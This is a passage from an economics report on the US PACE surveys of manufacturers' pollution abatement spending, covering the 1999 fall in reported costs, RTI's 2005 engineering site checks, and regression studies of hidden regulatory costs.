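| Pulp mills (best estimate) | $109.17 | $118.46 | +8.5% |

The estimate for pulp mills is weak because the Census Bureau withheld some of the figures to protect individual companies. The true change could be anywhere from a fall of 2.9 per cent to a rise of 20.3 per cent.

Any explanation of the overall fall has to account for these differences between industries. If the 1999 form had made every plant report a quarter less, steel mills' actual spending would have had to grow by nearly half to produce the rise they reported. A fault in the form could still have affected industries unevenly, for example if steel mills kept better environmental accounts than refineries.

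### Did plants really spend less?

For refineries, at least part of the fall is probably real. According to the Census Bureau's 1994 report, abatement capital spending in petroleum and coal products rose from $917 million in 1990 to $2,685 million in 1992, and was still $2,572 million in 1994, while the industry was investing in cleaner fuels. The 1994 figure was a third of all manufacturing capital spending on air, water and solid waste abatement. Refineries' spending would naturally drop once they had built the equipment.

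The end of the refinery programme might account for roughly a quarter of the overall fall. A return to the 1990 level would have taken about $1.7 billion off the 1994 total, and the overall fall of 27.1 per cent is equivalent to about $6.8 billion at 1994 levels of output.

A shift towards cleaner industries could explain some more of the fall. In 1999, makers of computers and electronics shipped $464 billion of goods and reported $325 million in operating costs for treating pollution. The petroleum and coal products industry shipped $168 billion and reported $1,698 million. Faster growth in industries like electronics would lower spending per $1,000 of value added even if no plant cut its abatement budget.

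Becker and Shadbegian doubted that real changes could explain the whole fall. They accepted that capital spending might drop once plants had met new regulations, but found it much less plausible that operating costs and prevention spending would fall so far in five years. Operating costs continue after equipment is bought, since a scrubber bought in 1993 still needs power, chemicals and maintenance in 1999.

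The PACE figures for one industry, paper, can be checked against an outside survey. NCASI, the paper industry's environmental research body, surveyed pulp and paper mills. Its *A Survey of Pulp and Paper Industry Environmental Protection Expenditures* reports environmental capital spending of $0.63 billion in 1998 and forecasts $0.69 billion for 1999. The 1999 PACE survey shows $0.61 billion of treatment capital for paper manufacturing. The two surveys define the industry and the spending differently, but the figures are close enough to suggest that the PACE form did not miss a large part of this industry's capital spending.

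Alternatively, the 1994 figures may have been too high. The 1992 fallback rule let some plants report the entire price of a cleaner production line, which would have inflated the figure for integrated capital. Becker and Shadbegian thought it unlikely that the earlier surveys had generally overstated spending, because other research suggested that they had recorded too little.

### Less guidance and broader questions

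Becker and Shadbegian considered the 1999 instructions much less explicit than those of 1994, which had long lists of items to include and exclude. EPA left out some of this guidance deliberately. Iovanna and colleagues write that early drafts discussed pollution that falls as a by-product of modernisation and gave plants a place to estimate cost savings. EPA removed this material because some commentators found any treatment of the subject unrealistic, and it dropped guidance on estimating prevention costs because reviewers insisted.

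Poor guidance on joint costs cannot be the main cause of the overall fall, because plants didn't need that guidance to report the price of a scrubber, and spending on end-of-pipe equipment still fell by 25.9 per cent. Poor guidance may help explain why spending on integrated capital fell further, by 32.7 per cent or more, but the extra fall could also come from the merged question on prevention or from refineries finishing their clean-fuel projects.

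The design of the questions may have affected reported spending of all types. In 1994, plants reported operating costs under five headings, such as wages and energy, which would have reminded them of costs they might otherwise forget. In 1999, they gave a single figure for each medium. The position of a question may also have mattered. The question about pollution that crosses several media moved from the last page of the form to the second, and manufacturers' reported spending on it rose from about $84 million to $344 million. The questions about monitoring and administration moved to near the end.

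The task was harder because the Census Bureau mailed the forms in September 2000, when some of the spending was 20 months old, and because no plant had filled in a PACE survey for five years.

### The "information not available" box

Next to every spending question, the 1999 form had a box that plants could tick if information was "not available or not collected to provide an estimate". Under the instructions, plants without exact records were still meant to estimate carefully. The box was for plants that didn't keep the necessary records or couldn't get at them, for instance because the records were in storage.

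Blank answers had become a serious problem in the old survey. Iovanna and colleagues cite research showing that they rose from 29 per cent of cells in 1984–1986 to 57 per cent in 1988–1992. A blank could mean that the plant had spent nothing or that it did not know how much it had spent, and EPA intended the box to distinguish the two.

A ticked box was hard to interpret. Respondents might tick it because they were unsure whether the plant had any costs, because it had costs but they had no estimate, or because they distrusted the figure they had just entered. Capital and operating costs often shared a box, so a tick could refer to either. The Census Bureau later questioned some respondents, and most of those who had ticked the box had costs they had not estimated.

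The Census Bureau's data processing made the problem worse. Staff did not enter reported zeros, and they followed the Bureau's usual procedure of treating blanks as zeros. Iovanna and colleagues say the later corrections were imperfect. If ten plants each spend $100,000 on prevention and three of them tick the box instead of estimating, the survey total falls by 30 per cent to $700,000, although no plant has cut its spending.

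The size of the box's effect on the totals is unknown, because the published reports do not show how much spending belonged to plants that ticked it. Many plants would have left the item blank anyway, so the comparison depends on how many would have made an estimate if the form had not included the box.

### Editing, imputation and double reporting

The Census Bureau imputed some missing answers, meaning that it estimated them from similar plants. If those plants reported $3 of operating costs for every $1,000 of shipments, the estimate for a plant with $50 million of shipments would be $150,000. The Bureau first looked for at least five respondents in the same narrow industry and state, then widened the group if it found too few.

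It imputed only the operating costs of treatment, disposal and recycling. It had no reliable way to estimate other items plant by plant, so it warned readers to treat everything except operating costs as lower bounds. It therefore imputed no prevention spending, even for plants that had ticked a list of the prevention work they did. Earlier surveys had not imputed capital spending either, so this was not a change for end-of-pipe equipment.

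The Bureau's editing also tended to lower the total. The form asked for thousands of dollars, but some plants wrote the full amount, so $250,000 became $250 million. Staff looked for implausibly high answers of this kind and divided them by 1,000, but they did not look for implausibly low ones.

Double reporting had the opposite effect. Follow-up with respondents showed that a fair number of plants had entered disposal and recycling costs both under that heading and under solid waste treatment. Some had also reported prevention costs twice. The Census Bureau removed the obvious cases, but Becker and Shadbegian believed many remained. If so, the true 1999 total was lower than the published one, and the fall in reported spending would be larger than 27 per cent without the double counting.

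### What the evidence can separate

Becker and Shadbegian could isolate the effect of the new definition because most of the missing categories still appeared elsewhere in the 1999 tables. They could not isolate the other effects, and the published data cannot show how much of the 27 per cent was real, because the Census Bureau changed the instructions, the layout, the box and the processing at the same time, after four years without data. If it had sent the old form to some plants and the new form to similar ones for the same year, the difference between their answers would have measured the effect of the form.

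Later data strengthen the case that the 1999 form missed prevention spending in particular. The 2005 form had clearer instructions and no box. In the Census Bureau's report for that year, manufacturers' capital spending on prevention alone matched everything they had reported for prevention in 1999, and operating costs for 2005 were additional. Inflation was too low to explain the increase. Part of it arose because the 2005 figures include depreciation and some monitoring and administration, and refineries may again have been investing heavily. Prevention and recycling together made up 42 per cent of abatement capital spending in 2005, almost the same as the integrated share in 1994.

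Operating costs are more ambiguous. *Issues and Challenges in Measuring Environmental Expenditures by U.S. Manufacturing* shows that 444 plants that answered both the 1994 survey and a 2004 trial also reported lower costs in the later year, even though the trial form did not have the box.

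## Could plants identify these costs when engineers checked?

Before the 2005 survey, engineers checked the returns of 18 plants. For the capital costs that the engineers could estimate, the plants' total was within 3 per cent of the engineers' total, which is good evidence about spending on equipment such as scrubbers. Running costs agreed much less well. The engineers could check almost none of the spending on pollution prevention, so the exercise gave very little evidence about spending on cleaner production lines.

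EPA needed this evidence to get permission for another survey. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews federal surveys before agencies send them out, and like economists, who had long doubted it, OMB questioned whether plants could give meaningful figures. According to *Issues and Challenges in Measuring Environmental Expenditures by U.S. Manufacturing*, OMB had approved the 1999 survey for that year only, pending a review of the quality of the answers and the plausibility of the totals.

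There was reason to doubt the old returns. Gallaher and colleagues cite Census Bureau research on 1979 to 1988, when 6 per cent of the plants that reported abatement investment put it higher than their total capital spending. Between 5 and 10 per cent of plants reported more depreciation on abatement equipment than on all their equipment.

EPA arranged two tests of the draft survey form in 2005, both covering plants' spending in 2004. In the pretest, RTI, the research institute redeveloping the survey, sent the form to 18 volunteer plants and then visited them. In the pilot, the Census Bureau sent it to about 2,000 plants that were required to reply, and Becker and Shadbegian compared the answers with those for 1994.

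### How the engineers made their estimates

The volunteer plants included four paper mills, three steel plants, two power stations, a refinery and makers of chemicals, electronics, metal goods, plastics and furniture. Each employed between 115 and 2,700 people. After a plant returned its form, an RTI engineer and an economist went through the answers with the staff and toured the site to see the abatement equipment. RTI then worked out what that equipment should have cost to buy and run.

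For capital costs, the engineers used EPA manuals, industry publications, construction price guides and vendors' websites. For labour, they often multiplied the number of environmental staff by average wages. If a plant had left out the work of looking after its air pollution devices, they applied an EPA rule of thumb of half an hour per device per shift. A plant with ten devices, three shifts a day and 351 working days a year would need

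10 × 0.5 × 3 × 351 = 5,265 hours.

At $30 an hour plus 34 per cent for benefits, that is about $212,000 a year. (RTI's printed version of this example has 5,625 hours, apparently because someone swapped two digits.)

They estimated electricity use from the size of the motors. In RTI's example, a plant's pumps, aerators and fans total 4,110 horsepower and run all year, using 26,848 megawatt-hours. At $38.77 per megawatt-hour, that electricity costs about $1.04 million.

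Such estimates are rough. EPA claims accuracy no better than plus or minus 30 per cent when it estimates the cost of a proposed regulation, and the uncertainty can reach 50 per cent without site details. The engineers also expected their figures to be too low, because many plants install larger equipment than the manuals assume and pay extra for awkward layouts. So a plant that reported 20 per cent more than the engineers' figure may not have overstated its costs.

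### Close on capital, far apart on running costs

RTI could estimate 74 per cent of the $274 million that the plants had reported.

| Cost | Reported ($000) | Part the engineers could check ($000) | Engineers' estimate of that part ($000) | Reported as % of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital: treatment | 158,954 | 156,493 | 160,667 | 97% |
| Capital: disposal | 3,261 | 274 | 194 | 141% |
| Capital: prevention | 3,016 | 151 | 120 | 126% |
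| All capital (including recycling) | 165,256 | 156,927 | 160,997 | 97.5% |
| Salaries and wages | 23,137 | 17,681 | 12,785 | 138% |
| Fuel and electricity | 28,716 | 16,698 | 41,689 | 40% |
| Materials and supplies | 19,171 | 6,712 | 2,945 | 228% |
| Contract work | 23,882 | 4,757 | 3,110 | 153% |
| All operating costs | 94,905 | 45,848 | 60,529 | 76% |

The capital total agrees so well partly because two power stations accounted for 72 per cent of it. Nearly all of their money went on systems that remove nitrogen oxides from boiler exhaust. These systems are large, serve one purpose and have their own budgets. Without the power stations, the reported capital costs were still close to the engineers' estimate, at 11 per cent above it. RTI could compare capital costs at eight plants, and each plant's reported costs were between 89 and 114 per cent of the estimate.

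The engineers could check 98 per cent of the capital spending on treatment, but only 5 per cent of the capital spending on prevention. The table's 126 per cent for prevention is based on $151,000 of spending across all 18 plants, so it is almost no evidence of whether plants could split the cost of an integrated process change between abatement and production.

The 76 per cent figure for operating costs combines two very different results. The two power stations left out about $26 million of electricity, while the other 16 plants reported 34 per cent more than the engineers' estimate. EPA later dropped power stations from the 2005 survey, so the 34 per cent is more relevant to the published totals for manufacturing. It doesn't show that manufacturers overstated their costs, because the engineers expected their estimates to be low and could check only 56 per cent of these plants' operating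 costs.

Individual plants varied far more than the totals. Eight plants reported operating costs within 30 per cent of the engineers' estimate, six were more than 30 per cent above it, and four were more than 30 per cent below. A pulp mill reported nearly three times the engineers' figure. The refinery reported 19 per cent of the engineers' figure, but RTI could check only its wages, which were 3.5 per cent of its operating costs.

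RTI described three plants in more detail:

- A steel plant reported $589,000 in wages, and the engineers estimated $302,000. They came close to the plant's figure for the electricity used by its baghouses (large fabric filters that remove dust from exhaust air), but could account for less than half of the electricity it reported for treating wastewater. RTI contacted the plant again, and it could not explain the labour figure any further.
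- A power station reported $71 million for a new end-of-pipe system. The engineers put the whole project at $92 million and subtracted $16 million spent in 2003, leaving $76 million. The plant reported no electricity for its abatement equipment because it generates its own power and doesn't meter how much each process uses. Its staff said that the equipment took about 5 per cent of the plant's output, which RTI valued at $21 million.
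- A paper mill's total was 92 per cent of the engineers' figure. The two sides agreed on treatment equipment and natural gas, but the mill had left out the electricity for the devices that clean its boiler exhaust. It had also reported $265,000 for an excavator that RTI priced at $185,000.

The engineers' estimates relied partly on information from the plants. When RTI multiplied a plant's own count of environmental staff by an average wage, it checked only the wage. For capital projects that lasted several years, it asked the plant how much of the cost was for 2004. The power station's 5 per cent also came from the plant. Some of the agreement therefore shows only that the engineers and the plants used the same information.

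### What the plants' accounts recorded

None of the 18 plants had an accounting system dedicated to environmental costs. Capital spending was easier to identify because companies approve each project against a budget and often give it a code for its purpose, such as environmental protection, maintenance or quality improvement. A manager could look up the projects with the environmental code.

Even a purpose code did not always isolate the abatement cost. Stopping production loses money, so a plant that shuts down a line to fit pollution equipment has reason to do other repairs and upgrades at the same time. The cost of that other work can end up in the same project budget under the environmental code.

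Plants rarely coded operating costs by purpose. They recorded them by cost centre, which usually meant a production department. Large wastewater systems were often cost centres themselves, with their own staff, budget and electricity meter. One big steel plant's environmental cost centres, including those for wastewater, baghouses and road dust, together covered most of its abatement costs.

Cost centres saved time, but environmental managers at large plants often didn't know which items the accounts included and had little reason to find out. At smaller plants, the manager picked out the environmental items by hand and usually knew every abatement activity on the site, but might omit a cost that took too long to calculate.

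Electricity was the most common omission of this kind. One plant left out the power for its exhaust fans, the central refrigeration that cooled its condensers and the compressed air that cleaned its filters. Gallaher and colleagues conclude that plants in all sectors typically understated electricity, though their plant-by-plant results are more mixed. Of the 13 plants whose energy costs they could compare, seven reported less than the engineers estimated, two reported about the same, and four, including all three steel plants, reported more.

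Plants also missed small amounts of labour. Staff would say a task took only five minutes a day or fifteen minutes a week, and nobody counted it. Some plants left out the laboratory technicians who tested samples. The materials they missed could cost very little, such as one plant's twenty filter bags at $8 each.

A few large mistakes mattered more than all of these. One company left out its entire disposal cost because the waste was not hazardous. Including it would have more than doubled the company's reported operating costs. Another inflated its costs by about 40 per cent by including its whole sewer bill, most of which was for clean water. A third reported more than $300,000 of capital spending in a year when it had installed no abatement equipment, and its environmental manager could not say where the number came from.

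Researchers had worried that plants might deliberately exaggerate their costs. RTI saw no sign of this, and several plants left items out to be cautious. But managers limited the time they spent on the form. The form gave an expected time of ten hours, and several managers treated that as a maximum, though the 18 plants took 17 hours on average and one took 55.

Most plants said they would set up formal tracking if the survey became annual again, and expected this to halve the work. No survey followed the 2005 one, so they had little reason to set up the tracking.

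### The cases that plants found hard

Plants had little trouble reporting the cost of low-sulphur fuel. Several bought it and reported only the extra cost, as the incremental-cost rule required. RTI found that plants were generally comfortable with the idea of an incremental cost, but they had difficulty when an upgrade also made production more efficient.

One manufacturer had bought new spray guns for coating its products. The new guns were more accurate, so the plant used less coating, which saved money and released less solvent vapour. The respondent didn't know which benefit had led the company to buy the guns, and so couldn't tell whether to report them. More detailed accounts would not have helped, because an invoice shows what the guns cost but not why the company bought them. An engineer could not have split the cost into environmental and productive parts either, since both benefits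 came from using less coating.

Plants often had trouble identifying pollution abatement costs because headquarters typically made the investment decisions, while someone at the plant filled in the form. RTI's team sometimes had to explain the primary-purpose rule several times. Everyone eventually understood it, but some respondents still lacked the information to apply it.

RTI decided that trash compactors should count as abatement spending, because no plant would run one if it had no obligation to dispose of its waste safely. The choice of baseline was harder here because several plants ran compactors to save money. Their waste contractors charged by volume, so crushing the waste cut the bill by more than the machine cost. Compared with a plant that already has to pay for disposal, a compactor looks like an investment made for profit, which the primary-purpose rule would exclude.

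Whether a waste compactor counts as a pollution abatement cost depends on which environmental requirements the baseline removes. A compactor is an ordinary way to save money if the plant has to pay for a landfill anyway, but it would be useless if the plant could dump its waste for free. RTI's baseline assumed free dumping, but the plants had not realised that they were meant to assume this too.

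The survey excluded spending on worker safety, but air handling often served both worker safety and abatement. Many plants have to draw dust and fumes out of the building to protect workers, whether or not they filter the air afterwards. At large plants, the baghouse that filters the air may stand hundreds of feet away and have its own motors. RTI counted the motors that pulled air to and through the baghouse, but not those that moved it out of the building. Smaller plants often used a single fan for both. Some reported all of the fan's electricity as an abatement cost and others reported none, so two plants with identical equipment could report different costs.

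Savings were also hard to classify. One plant sold its sludge instead of burying it, which extended the life of its landfill from 25 years to 50. The plant therefore set aside about $200,000 a year for closing the landfill, rather than the $800,000 it would otherwise have needed. It wasn't sure whether the $600,000 difference counted as a cost offset and did not report it.

### High quiz scores and misplaced baghouses

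Plants did well in the pretest quiz, in which they sorted projects into treatment, prevention or neither. Ninety-two per cent correctly classified a wastewater clarifier as treatment, and 88 per cent correctly classified boilers altered to burn cleaner fuel as prevention. Eighty-two per cent correctly left out the profitable waste-capture unit described earlier.

The quiz questions were easier than the real task because they included the motive wherever the answer depended on it. Respondents were told that the waste unit's main purpose was profit, and that the plant would not have changed fuel without the regulation. For their own plant's spray guns, they would have to work out the motive themselves. The quiz also never required plants to calculate an incremental cost. High scores therefore show that respondents had learned the definitions, but not that they could find out why their company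 had bought something or what it would have bought instead.

When filling in the form, plants also made mistakes that the quiz had not predicted. On average they classed 10 per cent of their operating costs as prevention, and steel plants classed 35 per cent. RTI's team saw very few prevention activities on its visits and found that much of this spending was for baghouses. Two plants took "treatment" to mean a chemical process, and since a baghouse only catches dust, they reasoned that it prevented the dust from reaching the air.

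This mistake doesn't change a plant's total, but it makes prevention look larger than it was, so the true share in the pretest must have been well below 10 per cent. Perhaps these plants did little prevention in 2004, or perhaps the visitors couldn't see it. An engineer on a tour will notice a baghouse, but may not notice a process that was redesigned years ago to produce less waste. Gallaher and colleagues write that the effects of such redesign on operating costs are difficult to capture, because plants usually lack prices for the alternative and can't easily estimate what they would have done without environmental concerns.

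### How far eighteen volunteers can be trusted

Gallaher and colleagues concluded from the pretest that the plants' errors largely cancelled out and were not a significant source of bias in national estimates. They warned that the errors mattered for research on individual plants, and advised economists to use large samples and remove outliers.

Eighteen plants are too few to support the claim about national estimates, and according to the same report, the sample is too small for statistical inference. Two power stations omitted electricity worth more than a quarter of all the operating costs that the 18 plants reported. One more or one fewer such plant in the sample would have changed the balance of errors considerably.

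The absence of deliberate bias is weak evidence for the same reason. If 15 per cent of all plants deliberately distorted their answers, a random sample of 18 would still include none of them about 5 per cent of the time (0.85^18 ≈ 0.05). These plants were also not a random sample, because they had volunteered to let outsiders inspect their accounts and equipment. A company with poor records or something to hide would be less likely to volunteer.

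### The pilot and the plants that had answered in 1994

The Census Bureau mailed the pilot form to 2,051 establishments in July 2005. It chose plants and industries with a lot of abatement, and sent nearly 80 per cent of the forms to five sectors: paper, petroleum, chemicals, primary metals and electric power. By early October, 1,217 establishments had replied.

Only about 1 per cent of plants left the total for operating costs blank, and fewer than 1 per cent left the total for capital blank. In 14.6 per cent of the answers on operating costs, however, the parts did not add up to the total or at least one part was missing. The Bureau could correct most of these answers automatically.

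Nearly 13 per cent of respondents reported no abatement operating costs, which Becker and Shadbegian found hard to imagine in such industries. Some forms had gone to the offices of electricity companies instead of their power stations. Becker and Shadbegian suspected that some other respondents were not telling the truth, though they had no engineers on site to confirm this. Their view of respondents was less favourable than the one RTI formed from its volunteers.

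Becker and Shadbegian then looked at the 15 industries that had spent most on abatement in 1994. By 2004, operating costs had fallen as a share of shipments in all 15, and capital spending had fallen in 13. These comparisons could be misleading if the two samples contained different kinds of plants, so they also matched 444 plants that had answered both surveys.

| Abatement operating cost | Average change in real spending, 1994–2004 | Average change relative to shipments |
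|---|---|---|
| Total, without depreciation | −21% | −11% |
| Salaries and wages | +28% | +35% |
| Energy | +30% | +34% |
| Materials and supplies | −26% | −19% |
| Contract work and services | −46% | −38% |
| Depreciation | −9% | −6% |
| Air | +14% | +19% |
| Water | −49% | −40% |
| Solid waste | −48% | −35% |

To calculate these percentages, Becker and Shadbegian divided each plant's change in spending by the average of its spending in the two years, rather than by its spending in the first year. A plant that went from $100,000 to $50,000 has a change of −67 per cent, because the $50,000 drop is two-thirds of the $75,000 average. They then averaged across plants, so a small plant counted as much as a large one. The 444 plants' combined spending may therefore have fallen by more or less than 21 per cent.

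The drop in reported spending looks more like plants leaving out bills than cutting back on abatement. A general cutback should have reduced labour and energy spending too, but the falls were in materials and contract work, and in water and solid waste, where much of the contract work is sewer services and waste collection. This also matches what RTI saw at the plant that left out all its non-hazardous waste disposal.

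Labour costs may have risen partly because plants were meant to include employee benefits in 2004 but not in 1994. Adding benefits to an unchanged wage bill, at the 34 per cent rate RTI's engineers used, gives a rise of 29 per cent by this measure, almost the same as the 28 per cent in the table. Some plants did not add benefits, though, so the change in definition cannot fully explain the rise at every plant.

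The pilot may be consistent with the pretest, even though plants in the pretest reported more for materials and contract work than the engineers expected. RTI could check only about a quarter of the spending on those items, and the engineers' estimates and the 1994 returns are different standards of comparison. A plant could report more than a low engineering estimate and still leave out invoices it would have included ten years earlier.

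Becker and Shadbegian found that the pilot form and instructions were less explicit in many places than those for 1994. They thought this might have led plants to leave out costs.

### What EPA changed for 2005

Most of the changes were to the instructions. EPA added lists of what to include and exclude for each type of cost, and put short reminders on the form about materials, contract work and incremental costs. It clarified that all industrial waste disposal counted, hazardous or not. It also put page numbers on the form for the relevant definitions, because plants in the pretest had consulted the booklet as needed instead of reading it through.

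New worked examples showed how to estimate labour and electricity when the accounts did not separate them. The project team worried that plants would copy the wage and power rates from these examples instead of using their own, so it used round numbers, such as $50 an hour, to make clear that the rates were invented.

The form's label "treatment" became "treatment/capture" so that plants would report baghouses in the right category. EPA dropped the questions on production capacity and tradable permits, and the category for pollution affecting several media. It also dropped the question about the share of spending on hazardous pollutants, which many plants had answered with round guesses such as 0, 50 or 100 per cent.

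The form kept a line for product redesign, although the survey's definition of abatement excluded it. One refinery in the pretest had spent more than $100 million to make cleaner fuel, and Gallaher, Morgan and Shadbegian report that 75 per cent of refineries in the pilot had capital spending of this kind. Without a separate line, refineries might have entered this spending as abatement. The Census Bureau therefore collected the figure to keep it out of the other totals and did not plan to publish it.

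EPA sent the results and the revised form to OMB in November 2005, and OMB approved the survey for 2005 to 2007. Becker and Shadbegian mention no second pilot, so there is no direct evidence of how much the new instructions improved the answers.

These changes dealt mainly with costs that plants had forgotten or put in the wrong category. With better lists and examples, a manager could remember to include the sewer bill but still not know why headquarters had bought the spray guns. The project team also considered asking whether each plant had environmental cost centres, since these had greatly affected what plants could report, but decided that questions about accounting were too far from the survey's purpose. As a result, economists who use the 2005 returns can't tell which figures came from a cost centre with its own meter and which were one manager's estimate.

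## Did the reported figures understate what pollution control cost?

Economists also tested the PACE reports by checking whether plants that reported more abatement spending had total costs that were higher by the same amount. Their estimates of how much each reported dollar added to total costs range from less than 40 cents at paper mills to more than $10 at steel mills. Much of the disagreement comes from whether they compared different plants or followed the same plants over time. The tests provide little evidence about integrated process changes, which made up only a small part of the spending examined.

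### How the test works

Suppose a plant would cost $50 million a year to run without any pollution control, and it reports $1 million of abatement costs. If the report is complete and abatement has no side effects, the plant's total cost is $51 million. Nobody can observe the $50 million directly, but an economist can estimate it from the costs of other plants, or of the same plant in other years, after allowing for output and input prices. The equation is

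C = f(Y, P) + bR

where C is total cost, Y is output, P stands for the prices of labour, energy, materials and capital, and R is the reported abatement cost. The coefficient b, which can be called the hidden-cost coefficient, is the rise in total cost that goes with each extra dollar of reported abatement.

| b | Total cost of the plant | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | $50.4 million | Abatement saved $0.6 million elsewhere, or the plant reported too much |
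| 1 | $51.0 million | The report matches the cost |
| 3 | $53.0 million | Another $2 million is hidden in other accounts |

The table applies b to the whole $1 million for simplicity, but b measures the cost of one more reported dollar, which may differ from the average cost per reported dollar.

A coefficient of 1 doesn't prove that a report is accurate, because two errors can cancel out. If the plant really spends $2 million on abatement but reports only half of it, and the abatement saves $1 million on raw materials, its total cost is still $51 million.

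The value of b could differ from 1 because a plant's full cost depends on more than its direct spending. Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih (1999), in *The Cost of Environmental Protection*, wrote out the question a plant would have to answer to report its full cost. Besides direct spending, the question covers savings in other costs and cost-saving innovations, which lower b. It also covers less flexible operations, other investments that abatement crowds out, and delays in buying new equipment because the rules for it are stricter, all of which raise b. Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih regarded the PACE survey as asking, in essence, only about direct spending, and they doubted that many firms could answer the full question.

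### Comparing one plant with another

The test can also use productivity, meaning output relative to a weighted combination of labour, materials and capital. Inputs that a plant uses for abatement don't add to its output. If one plant uses 1 per cent of its inputs for abatement and another uses 3 per cent, the second plant's measured productivity should be about 2 per cent lower. A regression of productivity on the abatement share should give a coefficient of −1, which corresponds to b = 1.

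Under-reporting makes the coefficient more negative. *Pollution Abatement Expenditures and Plant-Level Productivity* (Shadbegian and Gray, 2003) gives an example in which half the plants spend 1 per cent of their inputs on abatement and half spend 3 per cent, but every plant reports only half of its spending. The reported shares, 0.5 and 1.5 per cent, differ by only 1 percentage point, while productivity still differs by 2 per cent. The coefficient is therefore −2, which means that each reported dollar is associated with $2 of lost productivity.

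The same two economists had first applied the test in the 1990s. Gray and Shadbegian (1994), in *Pollution Abatement Costs, Regulation and Plant-Level Productivity*, used data from 1979 to 1990 on 117 paper mills, 101 oil refineries and 51 steel mills. They divided each plant's abatement operating costs by its capacity, which they took from its two best years of output. An extra reported dollar went with $1.74 of lost productivity at paper mills, $1.35 at refineries and $3.28 at steel mills. (These are the figures that Gallaher and colleagues give as $1.80, $1.40 and $3.30.)

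All three estimates are above $1, but none differs significantly from $1 at the 5 per cent level. For steel, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about $0.97 to $5.59.

The figures also depend on how the economists adjusted for plant size. In an earlier version from 1993, Gray and Shadbegian divided abatement costs by the same year's output and got $2.26, $2.38 and $4.19. In a boom year, a plant's output and productivity rise together but its abatement spending hardly changes, so abatement falls as a share of output. High productivity then coincides with a low abatement share even if the plant has no hidden costs. Dividing by fixed capacity removes this problem.

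In *Estimating the Hidden Costs of Environmental Regulation*, Joshi, Krishnan and Lave (2001) reached a much higher estimate for 55 steel mills. They examined how total cost varied with the environmental costs that mills had correctly classified in their accounts, and interviewed corporate managers and plant accountants. Each extra $1 of these visible costs was associated with a $10 to $11 increase in total cost, so $9 to $10 was hidden in other accounts.

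There are grounds for caution about an estimate of this size. Morgenstern and colleagues examined an earlier steel study, which Joshi and Lave had written with two others in 1997 and which put the total at $7 to $12. That study estimated a percentage relationship: a 1 per cent rise in regulatory costs went with a 0.3 per cent rise in total cost. The figure in dollars then depends on how large regulatory costs are to begin with. At a mill with total costs of $100 million and regulatory costs of $3 million, it is

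(0.3% × $100 million) ÷ (1% × $3 million) = $300,000 ÷ $30,000 = $10.

At a mill of the same size with regulatory costs of $1 million, the figure would be $30. Morgenstern and colleagues found it implausible that the least regulated plants would have the highest hidden cost per dollar, especially since the ratio of production costs to regulatory costs can vary by a factor of 10,000 within an industry. The 2001 estimate is close to the earlier one and may have the same weakness.

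### Following the same plant over time

Morgenstern and colleagues estimated the dollar effect directly rather than through the percentage relationship. They also used fixed effects, which give each plant its own cost level. This removes lasting differences between plants, such as location or management quality, and leaves only year-to-year changes at each plant. Their data came from the PACE survey and two other Census Bureau sources, and included 404 to 717 observations for each of the four industries with the largest abatement spending in their sample.

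Morgenstern and colleagues found that the reported figures did not significantly understate the cost of pollution control. At pulp and paper mills, an extra dollar of reported abatement spending was associated with an increase of only 38 cents in total cost, significantly less than $1. The estimates for plastics, petroleum and steel were $1.38, $1.59 and $0.93, none significantly different from $1. The average across the four industries, weighted toward the more precise estimates, was 73 cents. (The researchers report b − 1, so 38 cents appears in their results as −0.62.) Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih (2001) reached the same conclusion in the journal version.

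When they reran their model without fixed effects, the average rose to $1.57, and petroleum and steel showed large hidden costs. The table shows that other economists' results also changed when they followed plants over time.

| Study | Industry | Cost per reported $1, comparing plants | Cost per reported $1, following each plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and Shadbegian, 1994 | Paper | $1.74 | $0.55 |
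| | Oil | $1.35 | $0.97 |
| | Steel | $3.28 | $2.76 |
| Morgenstern and colleagues, 1999 | Paper | $0.92 | $0.38 |
| | Plastics | $0.87 | $1.38 |
| | Oil | $2.56 | $1.59 |
| | Steel | $2.98 | $0.93 |
| Shadbegian and Gray, 2003 | Paper | $3.11 | $0.32 |
| | Oil | $1.80 | $3.45 |
| | Steel | $5.09 | −$1.97 |

The estimate falls in eight of the ten rows. The choice of method would matter for the national total. Multiplying the $20.7 billion of operating costs reported for 1994 by the two averages from Morgenstern and colleagues gives $15.1 billion using the average that follows the same plants over time, and $32.5 billion using the one that compares plants with each other. Neither is a proper correction, because the averages cover four industries and apply to additional dollars of spending, not the whole amount.

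### Badly run plants and noisy reports

Comparing plants gives a coefficient that is too high if badly run plants spend more on everything. Suppose two plants make the same product in the same quantity, and both report their abatement costs correctly. The well-run plant spends $48 million on production and $1.0 million on abatement. The badly run plant spends $50 million and $1.5 million. Their total costs differ by $2.5 million and their reported abatement costs by $0.5 million, so b appears to be 5. If a new rule then adds $0.5 million to each plant's abatement costs, each plant's total cost also rises by $0.5 million, and an economist who follows the plants over time gets the correct answer of 1.

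Gray and Shadbegian checked for this problem by controlling for each plant's productivity five years earlier. The estimates fell from $1.74 to $1.51 for paper, from $1.35 to $1.04 for oil and from $3.28 to $2.36 for steel. Lasting differences between plants therefore explain part of the apparent hidden cost, though past productivity is only a rough measure of how well a plant is run.

Following plants over time has the opposite weakness. If a plant spends $1.0 million on abatement every year but reports $0.8 million, then $1.2 million, then $1.0 million, its total cost doesn't move with its reports, and the estimate of b is zero. Random errors in R shrink the estimate to the true b times the share of the variation in R that is real. That share is smaller when an economist follows plants over time, because real abatement spending varies mostly between plants.

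In Gray and Shadbegian's data, differences between paper mills made up 81 per cent of the variation in abatement costs. Suppose that year-to-year reporting errors made up another 10 per cent and real changes at each mill the remaining 9 per cent. If the true coefficient were 1, an economist who used all the variation would estimate it as 0.90, while one who used only the changes at each mill would estimate it as 9 ÷ 19 = 0.47. Errors of this size could account for much of the fall in the estimates for paper mills.

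Errors this large are plausible, because plants left answers blank on the old forms and engineers on later site visits found electricity and labour missing from the reports. Gray and Shadbegian also had to fill in abatement costs for years when a plant was not in the PACE sample. The reports still contained some real information, since *What Determines Environmental Performance at Paper Mills* (Shadbegian and Gray, 2003) found significantly lower emissions at mills with more air pollution abatement capital.

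Morgenstern and colleagues considered reporting errors a smaller problem than unmeasured differences between plants. They argued that errors would pull their estimates of b − 1 towards zero, so the true overstatement at paper mills must be larger than 62 cents per dollar. They also compared years that were further apart, which should reduce the effect of errors, and got similar though less precise results.

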